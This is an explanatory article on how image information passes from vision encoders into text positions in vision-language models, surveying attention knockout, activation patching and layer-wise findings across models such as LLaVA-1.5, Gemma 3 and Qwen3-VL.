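# Tracing how image information passes from the vision encoder into text positions in vision-language models

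## How does an image reach the language model?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. For example, given a photograph of a street and the question "What colour is the bus?", it might answer "Red". Most of these models join two networks that were first trained separately. One is a vision encoder, which turns the image into a list of vectors (rows of numbers). The other is a large language model, which predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A small module called a connector converts the encoder's vectors into vectors the language model can take as input.

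When a vision-language model says that the bus in a picture is red, the colour is first represented in vectors for parts of the picture, and the word "red" is produced from the last in a row of vectors for words. Information must therefore pass from the image vectors to the text vectors. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, want to know where and at which layers this happens. The possible answers depend on the model's architecture.

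### From pixels to image tokens

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient example because it is simple and much of the tracing work uses it. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) built it from a CLIP vision encoder, a two-layer connector and Vicuna, an open language model with 7 or 13 billion parameters. OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with their captions.

The encoder takes a square image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Since 336 / 14 = 24, this gives 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in all. Each patch starts as 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and the encoder maps these to a vector. The vectors then pass through transformer layers (24, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026)), and in every layer each patch vector can take in information from all the others. The output is again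 a 24 by 24 grid of vectors, as described in *Imp* (2024), a paper on small LLaVA-type models.

Each of these vectors keeps its place in the grid but no longer describes that place alone. The vector over a wheel of the bus may well carry information about the rest of the bus or the street. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) move features from one version of a photograph into another, and they caution that features from inside an object's outline can hold information from outside it.

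The encoder's vectors then pass through a connector. In the first LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the connector was a single matrix W, used in H = W · Z, where Z stands for the encoder's vectors and H for the result. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a two-layer MLP (multilayer perceptron), which consists of a matrix, a nonlinear function and a second matrix. This modestly raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about images, from 1,323.8 to 1,355.2. Both versions apply the same weights to each patch vector separately, so the connector changes the form of each vector but moves nothing between patches. Each output vector has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion model and 5,120 in the 13-billion model. *ViCA* (2026) lists these widths for the two language models, which use the same widths for words.

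The connector's 576 output vectors are the image tokens. The language model receives them in the same input sequence as the words, ahead of the question.

According to *Imp*, LLaVA-1.5 was trained in two stages, with its CLIP vision encoder frozen throughout. The first stage trained only the connector, and the second trained the connector and the language model together. All the image information LLaVA-1.5 receives therefore comes through features that CLIP had already learned from matching pictures with captions.

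### What happens at each position

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write out the language model's computation in a form that leaves aside some details, such as normalisation. Every position in the input has a running vector, its residual stream. At the start this is just the image token or the word vector at that position. Each layer then adds two terms to it:

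h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + f(i, ℓ)

Here i is the position, ℓ is the layer, a is the output of the attention heads, and f is the output of the MLP layer.

An attention head is the part that lets one position draw on others. The 7-billion LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 32 heads in each. From the residual stream at every position, a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, each with 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key at every position j:

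weight(i, j) = softmax over j of [ q(i) · k(j) / √128 + M(i, j) ]

The softmax turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The head then multiplies each position's value by its weight and adds up the results. Another matrix maps this sum back to 4,096 numbers, which are added to the residual stream at position i. When the weight on position j is large, position i is said to "attend to" position j or, more loosely, to "read" it.

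The MLP layer has the same general form as the connector but sits inside the language model. Its only input is the vector at position i, which it expands to 11,008 numbers, passes through a nonlinear function and shrinks back to its original size.

The remaining term, M, is the causal mask. It equals 0 when j is at or before i and minus infinity when j comes after i. The softmax raises e to the power of each score, so a score of minus infinity gives a weight of exactly zero. The mask is needed because a language model is trained to predict the next token, and it would learn little if it already had access to that token.

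These definitions imply that information can move between positions only through attention, in the weighted sum inside each head. The additions, the MLP layer, the normalisation and the final step that turns a vector into a prediction all work on one position at a time. Zhang and colleagues' whole method depends on this, because it means an experimenter can stop information from passing between two sets of positions by cutting only the attention between them.

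In LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens come before the question, so the causal mask also prevents them from attending to it in any of the 32 layers. If a user asks about the colour of the bus in an image and then, in a fresh run, about the number of pedestrians, the residual streams at the 576 image positions are the same both times in every layer. The model can therefore select the information relevant to the question only at the text positions, through their queries.

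The causal mask also applies among the image tokens. They enter as a flattened sequence of 576, so each can attend to earlier image tokens but not later ones. The encoder has already mixed information between patches in every direction, which reduces the effect of this restriction.

### Two routes from the image to the answer

The model predicts the first word of its answer from one vector only, the residual stream at the last input position after the last layer. This is the answer position. A matrix multiplies that vector to give a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the model to say "red" because the bus is red, the colour must somehow have reached this vector. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, distinguish two routes:

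- Direct pathway: image tokens → answer position
- Text-mediated pathway: image tokens → question tokens → answer position

Each arrow represents attention and points from the position that supplies the information to the position that receives it. On the direct pathway, the colour stays in the residual streams of the image tokens over the bus until, at some layer, a head at the answer position attends to them and copies it. On the text-mediated pathway, the position of the word "bus" first attends to those image tokens and adds the colour to its own residual stream. The answer position later gets the colour by attending to the word "bus", so it does not need to attend to the image tokens.

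The text-mediated pathway needs at least two layers, while the direct pathway needs only one. Attention in layer ℓ operates on the output of layer ℓ−1, so what a question token takes in at layer 10 becomes available to the answer position at layer 11 at the earliest. This timing difference helps researchers distinguish the two pathways by blocking attention or swapping activations between runs, layer by layer.

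The definitions simplify the models a little. Salazar and colleagues leave special tokens, such as the markers between speakers' turns, out of both sets, although the architecture allows image information to pass through those positions too. A model with 32 heads in every layer can also use both routes at once, and the architecture doesn't determine which one carries the answer to a given question.

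### Fewer tokens, and tokens without a place

LLaVA-1.5 keeps one token for every patch. This takes much more compute at higher resolutions, since attention compute grows with the square of the sequence length, and many later designs compress the image before it reaches the language model.

Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, reduces the number of image vectors by averaging. Its encoder, a version of SigLIP (a relative of CLIP), divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 14-pixel patches, which gives a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 vectors. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 4 by 4 average pooling that reduces this grid to 16 by 16, or 256 image tokens. Each token therefore covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. A linear projection then brings the tokens to the language model's width, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*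 (2026). Any difference between patches in a square that cancels out in the average is lost before the language model starts, so no experiment on the language model alone can find it.

BLIP-2, an earlier system, uses a small transformer with 188 million parameters, called the Q-Former, as its connector. The Q-Former has a fixed set of learned query vectors. As *BLIP-2* (2023) explains, these draw on the encoder's output through cross-attention, in which the queries come from one set of vectors and the keys and values from another. The number of output vectors stays the same whatever the image's resolution, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives 32 or 64 as typical. After a linear projection, the output vectors go before the text, much as LLaVA's image tokens do. An experimenter can intervene on "the tokens over the bus" in LLaVA-1.5, with the caution already given, and roughly in Gemma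 3, but BLIP-2 has no such set of tokens to pick out in advance, because any output vector may contain information from anywhere in the image.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that has no vision encoder. It cuts the image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and multiplies the raw pixel values by a single large matrix. It then adds information about each patch's position, normalises the result and passes it to the language model. The other sizes of Gemma 4 keep a vision encoder of 150 or 550 million parameters. In the 12-billion model, the language model has to do work that CLIP does for LLaVA-1.5 before any image tokens exist.

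### Which tokens can read which

Whether image tokens can attend to the question depends on the attention mask, and not every model uses the same mask as LLaVA. Gemma 3 lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions but keeps the causal mask for text (Ji, 2025, *Gemma explained*). The first image token can therefore attend to the last, but image tokens still cannot attend to the question because it comes after them.

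PaliGemma, another Google model, removes the mask from both the image and the prompt. *PaliGemma* (2024) explains that this lets image tokens "lookahead" at the task and update their representation to suit it. The vectors at the image positions therefore vary with the question, and information can also pass from the question into the image tokens and from there to the answer. InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2, gets a similar effect earlier, in its connector, the Q-Former. Liu and colleagues describe this Q-Former as instruction-aware, meaning that the user's text influences which visual features it extracts.

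In five of every six layers of Gemma 3, each position can attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. A short question right after the image is close enough to attend to it in every layer. In a long conversation, the answer position may be too far from the image, and can then attend to it directly only in every sixth layer.

### One point of entry or several

In all the models so far, the image enters the language model only at the input. Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision instead keeps image vectors out of the input sequence. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* that these vectors serve only as keys and values in special cross-attention layers, where the text positions supply the queries. In the 11-billion-parameter model, 8 of the language model's 40 layers are cross-attention layers (3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38, counting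 from zero). An image supplies between 1,601 and 6,404 vectors, depending on its resolution.

These vectors have no residual stream in the language model, so layer 38 receives the same ones as layer 3, whereas LLaVA's image tokens change at every layer. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, for each patch, the model joins the outputs of the 4th, 8th, 16th, 24th and 31st encoder layers with the final output. Both pathways still exist in this design, since the answer position can attend to the image directly or to a question token that has done so, but image information can enter the text at only eight layers.

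Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba, combines the two approaches. Its connector merges each 2 by 2 block of encoder vectors into one image token, and these tokens go into the input sequence as in LLaVA. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes a mechanism called DeepStack, which takes vectors from three levels of the encoder, passes them through separate connectors and adds them to the residual streams at the image positions in the first three language-model layers. This gives the image four entry points without lengthening the sequence. LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and Gemma 3 have only one entry point, while the 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-Vision has eight.

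Du and colleagues tested which entries decide a model's answer by giving them conflicting pictures. They recoloured one object in each photograph from red to blue, then fed the altered version either to the ordinary input (the main entry) or to the deeper ones (the later entries). In the 8- and 32-billion versions of Qwen3-VL, changing the picture at the main entry altered 65 to 74% of the answers about the object, while changing it at the later entries altered none. In the model that first used DeepStack, where the later entries carry a higher-resolution view of the image, changing the main entry altered 5% of the answers and changing the later ones altered 63%.

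The image features that Qwen3-VL adds after the input have some influence on its answers, at least when the main image input is poor. In tests with synthetic pictures of striped shapes, later features that showed the wrong stripe direction switched 20% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers when the main image was sharp, and 81% when it was slightly blurred. Swapping only the image tokens at the input therefore does not fully replace one image with another, because three later additions from the old image remain.

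## How do attention knockout and activation patching trace information?

To test whether a model uses the information at a position, researchers change part of the computation and measure how the answer changes, as Du and colleagues did when they fed conflicting pictures to different entry points. This test is needed because the vector for the word "bus", for example, may contain the colour of the bus without influencing the answer. Most of the tracing work relies on two interventions: attention knockout, which blocks chosen positions from attending to others, and activation patching, which replaces vectors in one run with vectors from another.

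### Blocking attention

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how two text-only models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They took the idea from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to learn what it does. Zhang and colleagues later applied the method to LLaVA models.

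A knockout changes only the mask M, which the attention formula adds to each score before the softmax. In M(i, j), the query position i receives information and the key position j supplies it. To block i from attending to j, the experimenter sets

M(i, j) = −∞

for that pair, in every head of the chosen layer, as the causal mask already does when j comes after i. Nothing then passes from j to i in that layer. To block the direct pathway in LLaVA-1.5, the experimenter makes this change for the answer position and each of the 576 image tokens. Blocking the first step of the text-mediated pathway takes 576 changes for every question token.

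The order of the indices in the mask is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues write the mask as M(s, t) and first define s as the query and t as the key, but in their knockout formula s belongs to the set that supplies information and t to the set that receives it. Applied literally, the formula would stop the image tokens from attending to the question. The causal mask already does that, so the experiment would change nothing. Their description in words has the correct order, and the large effects they report fit that description and not the formula. The terms "query" and "key" are clearer than "source", which Geva and colleagues use for the position that receives information and Zhang and colleagues use for the position that supplies it.

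A knockout also has a side effect. Suppose that in one head the answer position puts a weight of 0.2 on the image tokens, 0.5 on the question tokens and 0.3 on everything else. After the experimenter blocks the image, the softmax still makes the weights sum to 1, so it divides the remaining ones by 0.8:

- question: 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625
- everything else: 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375

The head loses the contribution from the image positions, and the contributions from all other positions grow by a quarter. If the image had held 0.9 of the weight, the others would have grown tenfold. A fall in the answer's probability can therefore come from the missing image information, the amplified contributions, or both. The amplification can also hide the loss of image information if the question tokens already contain the same information. Setting the value vectors of the blocked positions to zero would avoid the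 amplification, since the other weights would stay at 0.5 and 0.3. Geva and colleagues mention a method of this kind and treat its blocking effect as equivalent to that of their own, but only their own method amplifies the other contributions.

Another side effect comes from blocking attention to the first position in the input. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, this usually lowered the answer's probability substantially, whichever word was there. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject of the sentence, the probability fell by up to 60%, compared with up to 40% when they left the first position unblocked. The same problem can occur in a vision-language model if the blocked positions include the first one.

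### Why experimenters block several layers at once

Blocking a single layer often has little effect, because the information can cross in an earlier or later one. Geva and colleagues call this leakage. To reduce it, they blocked a window of consecutive layers and moved the window through the network one layer at a time. The window spanned 9 of GPT-2's 48 layers and 5 of GPT-J's 28. Zhang and colleagues also used a 9-layer window, in a LLaVA model with 40 layers.

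Windows make the results less precise. With 9 layers blocked around layer 10, the knockout cuts layers 6 to 14, so a drop plotted at layer 10 could come from any of them. Suppose that layer 10 alone moved the colour of the bus into the question tokens. The windows centred on layers 6 to 14 all contain layer 10, so each would stop the transfer, and the plot would show a dip nine layers wide. Windows are also shorter at the bottom of the network. If layers are numbered from zero, a window around layer 0 can cover only layers 0 to 4.

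The best window width depends on how many layers process the same information. When Geva and colleagues cut off the words that express the relation (such as "is owned by") in GPT-2, blocking a single layer made no clear difference, but blocking a wider window did. They suggest that several layers process this information. Zhang and colleagues tried seven widths from 1 to 15 on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The broad pattern stayed the same, but as the window grew, the drops became deeper and two separate drops gradually merged into one. A deeper drop is expected with a wider window because the model loses more connections, so it is not evidence that the layers in the middle of the window matter more.

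Salazar and colleagues block a pathway in all layers at once. This rules out leakage along the blocked connections but does not show which layers the information uses.

### Measuring a drop

Zhang and colleagues measure the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer:

change = (p₂ − p₁) / p₁ × 100%

Here p₁ is the probability before the knockout and p₂ the probability after it. If "red" falls from 0.80 to 0.32, the change is (0.32 − 0.80) / 0.80 = −60%. A fall from 0.05 to 0.02 is also a 60% drop, though it means much less in practice. Zhang and colleagues limit this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly.

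A change of −60% can leave the answer unchanged. If "blue" has a probability of 0.25 after the knockout, the model still outputs "red". Salazar and colleagues instead report the change in accuracy, which would be zero in this case. The two measures can therefore give different results for the same knockout, and comparisons between studies must account for this.

### Swapping activations between runs

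Activation patching became widely known through Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who called their version causal tracing. They wanted to know where a text-only model recalls facts, and ran it three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter stores all its internal vectors.
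2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. The last run repeats the corrupted one, except that the experimenter puts back one stored vector, at one position and one layer. The later layers then continue from there.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored vector carries information that matters for the answer. In GPT-2 XL, across 1,000 facts the model knew, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct word from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the most influential vector at the last word of the subject raised it to 19.5%.

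Salazar and colleagues use two intact images instead of a damaged input. The original run might use an image of a red bus and the counterfactual run an image of a blue one, with the same question in both. They then repeat the original run, but at one layer they replace the vectors for all the image tokens, all the question tokens or the answer position with those from the counterfactual run. Each replaced vector needs a counterpart at the same position, which is one reason to keep the question identical.

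Their restoration score measures how far the patch moves the model towards the counterfactual answer, here "blue":

restoration score = (P_patched − P_original) / (P_counterfactual − P_original)

All three terms are probabilities of "blue". Suppose they are 0.05 in the original run, 0.85 in the counterfactual run and 0.45 after the patch. The score is (0.45 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5, so the patch closes half the gap. Salazar and colleagues keep only pairs in which the model answers both images correctly. They also set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1, so a patch that makes "blue" less likely gets the same score as one that does nothing.

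In LLaVA-1.5, replacing all the image tokens at the input must give a score of 1, because it is equivalent to giving the model the other picture. Replacing the residual stream at the answer position after the last layer must also give 1, because the model predicts its answer from that vector alone. The pathways differ in the layers between these two points.

On the text-mediated pathway, the score for the image tokens should fall once the question tokens have received the colour information, because changing the image tokens after that is too late to affect the answer. The score for the question tokens should rise at about the same layers, then fall once the answer position has attended to them. On the direct pathway, the score for the question tokens should stay near 0 at every layer, while the score for the image tokens should stay high until the answer position attends to them.

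Patching the residual stream usually does not require a window of layers. The residual stream at layer 10 contains everything the first ten layers added, so a single patch there replaces all of it. Salazar and colleagues repeated their experiment with windows of three layers and found the same pathways.

The output of a single attention or MLP layer contains only what that layer added. When Meng and colleagues restored these outputs one at a time, the effects were generally negligible, so they restored ten consecutive layers together, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. For example, the result plotted at layer 17 comes from restoring layers 13 to 22, much as with a knockout window.

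### The cost of patching, and a shortcut

Each activation patch needs its own run of the model. Testing each image token separately at each layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 would take 576 × 32 = 18,432 runs for one image and question. Patching three groups of positions at each layer takes 3 × 32 = 96 runs.

A cheaper method, attribution patching, estimates all the effects together. The experimenter runs the model on both inputs and then computes, in one backward pass, how sensitive the output is to each internal vector. For a vector a, the estimate is

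effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · gradient of the output measure with respect to a_corrupted

This is a straight-line approximation, so it can be wrong when the output responds to a change in a strongly curved way. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared it with full patching on two models that control robots. The estimates closely matched the full results for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5. A researcher who uses the shortcut on a new model therefore has to check at least some of the estimates by full patching.

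Experimenters can also patch in the opposite direction by putting a corrupted vector into a clean run. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) does this for single attention heads on a text-only task. Its score is 0 when the patch has no effect and 1 when the patch does as much damage as corrupting the whole input. The two directions can rank the same heads differently. For example, if two heads hold the same information, restoring either one in a corrupted run may bring the answer back, but corrupting either one in a clean run may do little because the other still supplies that information.

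### Noise or a different picture?

The result of a patching experiment depends on the second input. Early work on images followed Meng and colleagues in using noise for this input. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, built the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model. They studied BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2. BLIP has an image encoder, a question encoder that uses the image through cross-attention, and a decoder that produces the answer.

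They multiplied all 577 vectors from BLIP's image encoder by random noise, then restored one vector at a time in the question encoder or the decoder. The questions were about colours, and BLIP answered 80% of them correctly. Restoring a vector in the question encoder had a large effect only in the last of its 12 layers. In the decoder, the effect was concentrated in the last three layers.

To explain the late effect, Palit and colleagues suggest that either the image is irrelevant until the last layers or the last layers override what earlier ones contribute. BLIP's design suggests a third explanation. When the experimenter restores a vector in an early layer of the question encoder, later layers can take in the corrupted image again through cross-attention, but a vector restored in the last layer goes straight to the decoder. The late effect may therefore reflect whether later layers can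 undo the restoration more than where BLIP first uses the image.

The strength of the noise also matters. Palit and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5, because weak noise made restoration trivial and very strong noise made it impossible. The effect did not change steadily with the strength of the noise, and they could not explain why. Meng and colleagues used noise three times the normal spread of the word vectors. Noise equal to that spread changed the answers so little that there was hardly any effect to trace.

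A more basic objection is that noise produces vectors unlike any in the model's training, so the model's response to them may reveal little about how it handles a photograph. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda on text-only models, in which adding noise to word vectors gave illusory results. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing a word with a related one instead, so that the result is still an ordinary sentence. Golovanevsky and colleagues extend this to images with "semantic image pairs", which use a second, related image instead of noise.

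Such a pair has its own problem, because two images rarely differ in one respect only. If the second photograph shows a blue bus on a different street, a patch brings in the street along with the colour. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, make this criticism and try to change only the part of the image that the question is about. Their procedure has several steps:

- GPT-4o rewrites the question with one detail changed, for example "red" to "green".
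- A segmentation tool finds the outline of the object in question.
- An image editor changes the object to match the new question and leaves the rest of the picture alone.
- The researchers inspect the results and discard about 10% of the edited images, because the edit failed or spread beyond the object.
- They keep only cases in which the model answers correctly on the original image and wrongly on the edited one.

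They applied this to the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, using a sample of 12,647 questions. In both models, image and text information combined mainly in layers 6 to 15, with information about objects combining earlier than information about attributes and relations. At the last position, the most influential attention layer in LLaVA-1.5 was layer 16 and the most influential MLP layer was layer 18. In InstructBLIP, they were layers 13 and 23. Most of the questions were yes/no ("Is the object red?"), so the results may not extend to counting or multi-step reasoning.

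Even a careful image edit spreads to tokens outside the edited area, because CLIP mixes information between image patches. Activation patching that covers only the tokens over the bus may therefore miss part of the edit's effect.

Salazar and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by using drawings of coloured shapes, where they can change a shape without changing its colour or position. For photographs, they mirror the image and swap "left" and "right" in the correct answer. Mirroring moves everything in the picture, but it adds no objects and leaves the question about as difficult as before.

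A matched pair also limits the experiment to information that differs between the two images. If both show a bus and only its colour changes, the patch can trace the colour but not the presence of the bus, which is the same in both runs. Noise removes both pieces of information, so it can trace either, but it puts the model in an unusual state.

The choice of pair also matters. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions given to their two robot models in five ways. Both models reacted strongly to deleting the instruction or reversing a direction in it, but much less to an instruction about an object that was not in the scene. Testing only that last change might have suggested that language hardly mattered to the robots.

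### Necessary, used or sufficient?

A statement such as "the model relies on the direct pathway" can mean several things. The pathway may be one that the model cannot do without, one that it uses in a normal run, or one that is enough to produce the answer when nothing else is available. Salazar and colleagues assign a different experiment to each meaning:

| Question about a pathway | Experiment | Result that points to "yes" |
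|---|---|---|
| Is it necessary? | Block it with attention knockout | The model loses the answer |
| Is it used in a normal run? | Patch between two intact images | The answer follows the patched positions |
| Is it sufficient alone? | Replace the image with noise and patch in the question tokens from a run with the real image | The model recovers the answer |

Knockout results are clearest when the model fails. If blocking a pathway ruins the answer, and the amplified weights did not cause the failure, the model needs that pathway. If the answer survives, the model may still use the pathway when it is not blocked. Earlier studies of text-only models found backup components that partly took over when researchers disabled the main ones. Salazar and colleagues report that vision-language models can switch between whole pathways in this way, so a knockout can show how a model copes with disruption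 without showing how it normally works.

Patching between intact images stays closer to a normal run, because it cuts no connections and every vector comes from an ordinary picture. It still creates a conflict that never occurs in practice, because the patched question tokens contain information about a blue bus while the image tokens encode a red one. If the model says "blue", the question tokens influenced the answer more than the image tokens did. In a normal run the two sources agree, and the model might use both. A score near 0 for the question tokens therefore means that the image tokens had more influence when the two conflicted, and the question tokens may still contain the colour.

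The third experiment removes this competition by using a noise image. The image tokens then contain nothing about the bus, so a correct answer must come from information that reached the question tokens in the other run. This setup would be a misleading test of which tokens the model normally uses, because it leaves the model no other source of information about the bus.

The kind of blank image can affect the result here as well. When Salazar and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-VL-4B could name objects in photographs in this way, it succeeded in 82% of cases with a noise image and 92% with a plain black or white one. For questions about position, the choice changed the result by at most about one percentage point.

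The choice of measure can also affect the result. In one test, the model had to say whether a shape was at the top, bottom, left or right of a drawing. With a noise image and patched question tokens, its most likely word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, and the restoration score was only 0.08. But when Salazar and colleagues compared only the four permitted answers, the correct one had the highest probability every time, so the question tokens did contain the position despite the low score.

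Similar disagreements exist for text-only models. Meng and colleagues concluded from causal tracing that MLP layers are mainly responsible for recalling a fact at the last word of its subject. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at that position. It also argues that the original tracing method does not suppress the influence of attention enough, and adds a knockout that directly blocks the output of each attention or MLP layer. The difference may come partly from the models and partly from the method, and separating the two would require running the same experiment on both groups of models.

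## At which layers do text positions take in image information?

Text positions take in most of the image information they need in the first half of the language model. Findings from knockout studies between 2024 and 2026 are largely consistent on this, across models with 4 to 76 billion parameters. Their results differ on how much the very first layers matter, and on whether the answer position also takes information directly from the image tokens.

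### Two drops in LLaVA-1.5

Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed of the early studies. They mainly studied LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose language model has 40 layers, and repeated the experiments on three related models with 32 layers each: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8B. All four use the same CLIP vision encoder.

The questions came from GQA, a dataset of questions about real photographs, with boxes marking each object's position. Zhang and colleagues chose six types of question that LLaVA-1.5-13B answers well and sampled about 920 image-question pairs of each type. Three of the types offer two options, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" The other three ask where in the picture an object is, what two objects have in common, and whether at least one of two things is present.

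The central experiment blocked question tokens from attending to any image token, in windows of nine layers. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the probability of the answer fell by about 60% on average when the window was centred on layers 0 to 4. It recovered for windows centred on slightly higher layers, then fell again near layer 10. This later drop averaged about 21% for four question types and was smaller for the two that involve comparing objects or combining conditions.

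To find out which parts of the image caused each drop, Zhang and colleagues used GQA's bounding boxes to separate the image tokens over the objects named in the question from the rest. Blocking the tokens outside the objects caused most of the early drop, and blocking the object tokens caused most of the drop near layer 10. They conclude that the question tokens first take in general information about the whole image and then details of the relevant object.

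Blocking attention from the answer position to the question tokens lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30% on questions about attributes such as material, mainly in the middle layers. Blocking attention from the answer position to the image tokens had almost no effect, except for a slight drop on questions about an object's location. In these experiments, the text-mediated pathway therefore carried nearly all the information the model needed.

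The layers at which the answer emerges fit this order. Zhang and colleagues used the "logit lens", which applies the model's final prediction step to a vector from an earlier layer to see which word it would produce. At the answer position, the probability of the correct word rose from near 0 to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers. The word appeared in lowercase at first, and later layers replaced it with the capitalised form. Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8B produced the capitalised form directly.

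If text positions have taken in the necessary image information by the middle of the network, the model should no longer need the image tokens after that. Zhang and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.6-13B by deleting the image tokens from the last 20 layers. Accuracy on six datasets stayed the same, and the model ran about 40% faster.

### How much do the first layers matter?

The early drop is the larger of the two, but it is harder to interpret. It comes mainly from losing parts of the image that the question does not mention. This is odd, because when a user asks what a door is made of, most of the useful information should be in the tokens over the door.

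On questions about attributes, the two drops also appeared when Zhang and colleagues blocked one layer at a time, so the windows did not create them. But in Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8B, blocking all the image tokens produced only one drop. Splitting the tokens by region still showed the same order in that model, with the surroundings mattering more in the lower layers and the object more afterwards. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the early drop was smaller than in the 13B model. All four models therefore show the same order, but not all of them show two distinct stages.

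The two groups of tokens also differ in size, since most patches usually lie outside the named object. Blocking the outside patches therefore removes more connections and usually more attention weight. This amplifies the other contributions, which can disturb the question tokens even if the blocked patches contained nothing useful. A fairer comparison would block equal numbers of tokens inside and outside the object.

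Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the early drop depends on blocking a few background patches where encoders such as CLIP tend to store information about the whole image. These patches have unusually large vectors, and an average image had 3.3 of them among its 576 patches. Leaving them out of both groups did not change the results.

A newer study suggests that most answers do not depend on the first layers at all. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, tested several models on six benchmarks, with 2,000 questions from each. They used two interventions:

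- Attention knockout: every text position, including the answer position, loses access to the image tokens in the chosen layers.
- Layer skipping: the same knockout applies, and the image tokens also pass through the chosen layers unchanged, as if those layers did not exist for them.

Each intervention was applied both cumulatively, adding layers from the input onward, and in windows of five layers. Performance is scaled so that 1 is the normal model and 0 is the model with no image in any layer.

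Palacios and colleagues skipped the first six layers for image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B, and performance stayed above 90% of normal. When they skipped about half the network, performance fell to chance. On text-only benchmarks, skipping only a few early layers for text tokens brought performance close to chance. The early layers seem to do work on words, such as assembling them from fragments, that image tokens do not need.

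This result appears to conflict with the 60% drop, especially since Palacios and colleagues blocked more text positions than Zhang and colleagues did. The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference, since an answer's probability can fall by 60% without lowering accuracy. The layers also differ slightly, because the nine-layer windows centred on layers 2 to 4 extend to layers 6 to 8. Model size is a less likely explanation, since Palacios and colleagues report similar results for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

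Together, the two studies suggest that question tokens take in some image information in the first layers, and that this raises the model's confidence in its answer. But if they don't take it in there, later layers can usually supply enough information for a correct answer.

### The middle layers matter most

The five-layer windows give a more precise location. Skipping layers hurt performance most around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, around layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and around layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. Removing the image in a window at the very beginning or end of the network did not affect performance. Palacios and colleagues report similar results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B and Cambrian-8B, which combines several vision encoders.

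The two interventions also help to separate the processing of image tokens from the transfer of their information to text positions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, both interventions began to reduce performance at about the same depth. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, blocking attention from text positions to image tokens in layers 6 to 12 did not reduce performance, but skipping those layers for the image tokens did. The image tokens in this model therefore need some processing before text positions take in their information. Attention knockout alone would not reveal this processing, because it leaves the image tokens' own computation intact.

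Training experiments point to the same region. Palacios and colleagues trained only layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model in LLaVA's second training stage and reached 98.9% of the fully trained model's performance. Training the other 21 layers instead gave 93.7%. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, training layers 8 to 25 gave 100.4%, compared with 98.0% for an equal number of layers outside that range. The gaps are modest, so the outer layers can also learn much of the task. The advantage of training the middle layers was largest on benchmarks that are hard to answer without the image.

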